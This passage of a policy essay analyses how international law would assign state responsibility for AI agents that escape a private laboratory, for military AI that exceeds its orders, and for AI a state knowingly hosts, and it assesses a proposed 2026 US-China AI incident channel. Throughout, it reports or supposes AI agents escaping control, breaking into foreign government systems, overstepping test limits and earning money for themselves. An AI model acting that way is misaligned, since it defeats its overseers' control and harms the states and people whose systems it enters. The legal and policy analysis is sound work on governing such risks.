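In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Lawyers call the standard *due diligence*, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts but not to succeed.

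A state's duty to keep its territory from being used to harm other states can extend to the acts of private companies. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia. A laboratory whose AI agents kept breaking into foreign computers would be a somewhat similar case, although the agents' behavior would be harder to predict than the fumes.

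Lawyers dispute whether a general duty of this kind applies online. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) that a patchwork of existing duties to prevent harm already applies there. In the same year, the British government said there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed only that states "should" not knowingly allow such use of their territory, and described this as voluntary.

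### Three systems under the same rules

The table shows how each rule applies to agents that escaped from a private laboratory, a military AI that exceeds its orders, and an AI that a state knowingly hosts.

| Rule | Private laboratory's escaped agents | Military AI that exceeds its orders | AI that a state knowingly hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ | No | Yes, through the armed forces that use it | Not by hosting alone |
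| Delegated authority | Only if the law gives the laboratory a public function | Not needed | Perhaps, for public work such as collecting taxes |
| Direction or control | No, if nobody gave instructions | Not needed | Only if the state directs the operation, or perhaps helps to plan it |
| Later adoption | Only if the government embraces the act | Not needed | Only if the government embraces the act |
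| Failure to prevent harm | Depends on what the government knew and could do | Possible as well | Likely, if it knows of the attacks and does nothing |

The United States would probably not answer for the Medicare breach. OpenAI is a private company, and nobody has suggested that the government told the company's agent to enter the portal. Governments also disagree about whether only entering another state's computers and reading files breaks international law. Whether the United States failed in due diligence depends on what its government knew, and a company's knowledge isn't automatically its government's. If developers follow the October guidance and report incidents to American agencies, the government will learn of them sooner and find it harder to claim ignorance, which could give officials a reason not to ask about them.

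Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of the government, so its tests of AI agents in July were Britain's own conduct, even when the agents overstepped their limits. No harm is known to have resulted, which makes it less likely that Britain broke any obligation.

A state could hardly escape responsibility for a military AI by showing that the AI disobeyed orders. But the International Law Commission wrote its articles on state responsibility with people in mind, and legal scholars disagree about whose conduct is at issue when a weapon makes its own choices. Magdalena Pacholska, in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023), argues that existing law is adequate because a commander always has to authorise the weapon's use. But she suggests that it might be fairer to treat systems that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state.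 Bérénice Boutin, writing in the same year on state responsibility for military AI, argues that a state may also be at fault for developing or buying a system without making sure that it can comply with the law.

Whether the AI counts as a tool or as an agent of the state matters when every human involved was careful. If it is a tool, a victim has to find a wrongful human decision, such as using an untested system near civilians, but if it is an agent, its own act may be enough to make the state responsible. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof reaches a similar result by another route, arguing that states should answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. All three are writing about weapons that a state has chosen to deploy. Treating a private laboratory's software as an agent wouldn't help a victim much, since the agent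 still wouldn't belong to a state.

A military AI might also escape and spend months earning money for itself. A soldier's purely private acts don't count as the state's, and a government could argue that its AI had become something like a deserter. That argument would be weaker if the AI was still using military passwords. The government might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when events beyond its control make it impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. A government that released an AI it knew it couldn't fully control would arguably have done so.

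The duty to prevent harm is the greatest legal risk for a state that knowingly hosts an AI. In 2007, the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys, even though the court didn't attribute the killings to Serbia. A host could argue that it couldn't reasonably shut down an AI that ran its hospitals. That argument would be less convincing if the host had put the AI in charge of them after other governments had complained.

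States have agreed to stricter rules for some dangerous technologies. Under space treaties from 1967 and 1972, a state answers for private launches from its territory and must pay for damage on the ground even if no one proves it was at fault. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Under a similar treaty for AI, a victim would not have to prove what the home state knew, but the states with the leading laboratories would have the most to lose by signing.

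Few of these disputes would reach a judge, since the ICJ hears only cases between states that consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in advance. The law matters more because it lets a state that has suffered a wrongful act respond with *countermeasures*, which are non-violent steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disrupting the responsible state's networks. If the accused government can show it isn't responsible, the other state has no legal ground for countermeasures against it.

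### What an accused government could offer

The victim has to prove its case. In the Corfu judgment, the ICJ refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would be. An accused government therefore has some reason to volunteer evidence even where the law doesn't require it.

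A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker who sent one would give up surprise. It should also contain enough detail to stop the AI, such as the addresses it is working from and the software flaws it is using. A government whose own hackers rely on the same flaws could lose the use of them. It would also be admitting that it knew about the AI, and would then have to do something about it.

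India gave no warning when one of its missiles flew into Pakistan in March 2022, and it said nothing for two days before blaming a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own inquiry and dismissed three air force officers that August. Pakistan didn't retaliate, but the missile had no warhead and killed nobody. Two days of silence would be much more dangerous if an AI were shutting down hospitals.

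Checked logs would be far better evidence than a denial, as the example of the accused rival showed, but they might reveal how a secret system works. A government could reduce this problem by giving a neutral party a *hash* (a short code calculated from the file) of each day's logs. Changing any entry afterwards would almost certainly produce a different hash, so the government could keep the logs secret and still prove later that nobody had edited them. A matching hash would not prove that the entries were true when the system wrote them, or that the government had no second, unlogged system.

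Outside investigators could look for a second system if the government let them in, but governments have sometimes chosen to lie instead. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed tainted meat. The anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory that was making biological weapons in breach of a treaty. Nobody had ordered the release, but the Soviet government couldn't say so without exposing the programme. A government that had lost control of a secret military AI would also have to choose between lying and exposing its programme. It might let in investigators from a neutral country and allow them to report only whether they had found an order, but no international body yet does this for AI.

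Shutting the AI down helps the victim most, but the government loses whatever the AI was doing for it. The shutdown is also ambiguous evidence, because an attack that stops within minutes of a complaint looks as if somebody called it off. A hasty shutdown may also destroy the records that would clear the government. If the government keeps a copy of the AI for investigators, the victim may suspect it of saving a weapon. Inviting the victim's engineers to watch the shutdown would answer some of these doubts, but they would also see much of the network.

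### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that their governments alert each other to AI incidents. The offer did not include export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and He already ran the two countries' trade talks. They also took charge of a new AI dialogue and held its first session that week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

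Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept calling the technology AI.

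The two governments also stressed different dangers. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi spoke of jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI" and of keeping it under human control (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Misuse is something people do, so the term doesn't obviously cover agents acting on their own, though the call for human control does. Bessent was more explicit, saying that later talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

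In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described a direct channel for either government to quickly report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That channel would suit escaped agents whose developer had recognised them, but it is less clear who would report an entrenched AI that no laboratory claimed.

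Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's account of the two leaders' meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

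The American side claimed more the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both governments kept to that, neither could easily blame a major attack by its armed forces on a machine acting alone. The agreement would not address agents that escaped from a private company.

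### Confidence-building or a ready excuse?

The channel can be useful even if the two governments don't trust each other. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence magazine, describes it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals easier to understand and accidental wars less likely. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

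These examples support modest hopes. Obama's message reached Russia, but it is hard to show that it changed what Russia did. Such measures are also easy to abandon. The essay notes that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, but argues that a rival's departure from an agreed routine can be a useful warning.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, thinks an AI hotline could be a step in the right direction, but notes that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. Neither the public statements from before the Shenzhen meeting nor the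 reports of its outcome settle either question.

A definition would have to exclude many minor cases. If governments had reported every disclosed case from July to October in which an agent reached someone outside its company, they would have sent about one alert a week, most trivial, and officials might have stopped reading them closely. If governments reported only attacks that killed people, the alerts would come too late to help. A workable rule might cover any agent that enters the other country's government or infrastructure networks, or that its developer can't stop. Even then, a government could report only what it knew, and the Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to eight weeks.

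The person who answers also needs the authority to pass a warning on. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible nuclear missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Officials may also refuse a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Treasury officials and a vice-premier can negotiate an AI dialogue, but other people will have to answer emergency calls at night. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which might help if it were linked to the AI channel. The line should also avoid networks that an AI could have entered,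 a worry raised in the RAND exercise.

The channel has no means of verification, so a state could attack and then report that its agents had escaped. An alert saying only that something had gone wrong would do little to hinder the attack. If the rules required every alert to include technical details that helped the victim stop the attack, an attacker would have to undermine its own operation to send one. An honest government would want to share those details anyway. The victim could check some of them within hours, without entering the other country's data centres.

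A government that says its military AI exceeded its orders is still legally responsible for what the AI did. A government that says the agents belonged to a private laboratory admits that it knows about them, and it may be legally responsible if it then fails to act. These consequences wouldn't stop a government that was already planning a war, but they might deter one that wanted to harass a rival at little risk.

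Alerts might be more believable if governments used them regularly. If a government had accurately reported a dozen minor escapes, its rival would be more likely to believe its report of a serious one. A government planning an attack could build the same record beforehand, but it would have to give its rival a year's worth of useful information.
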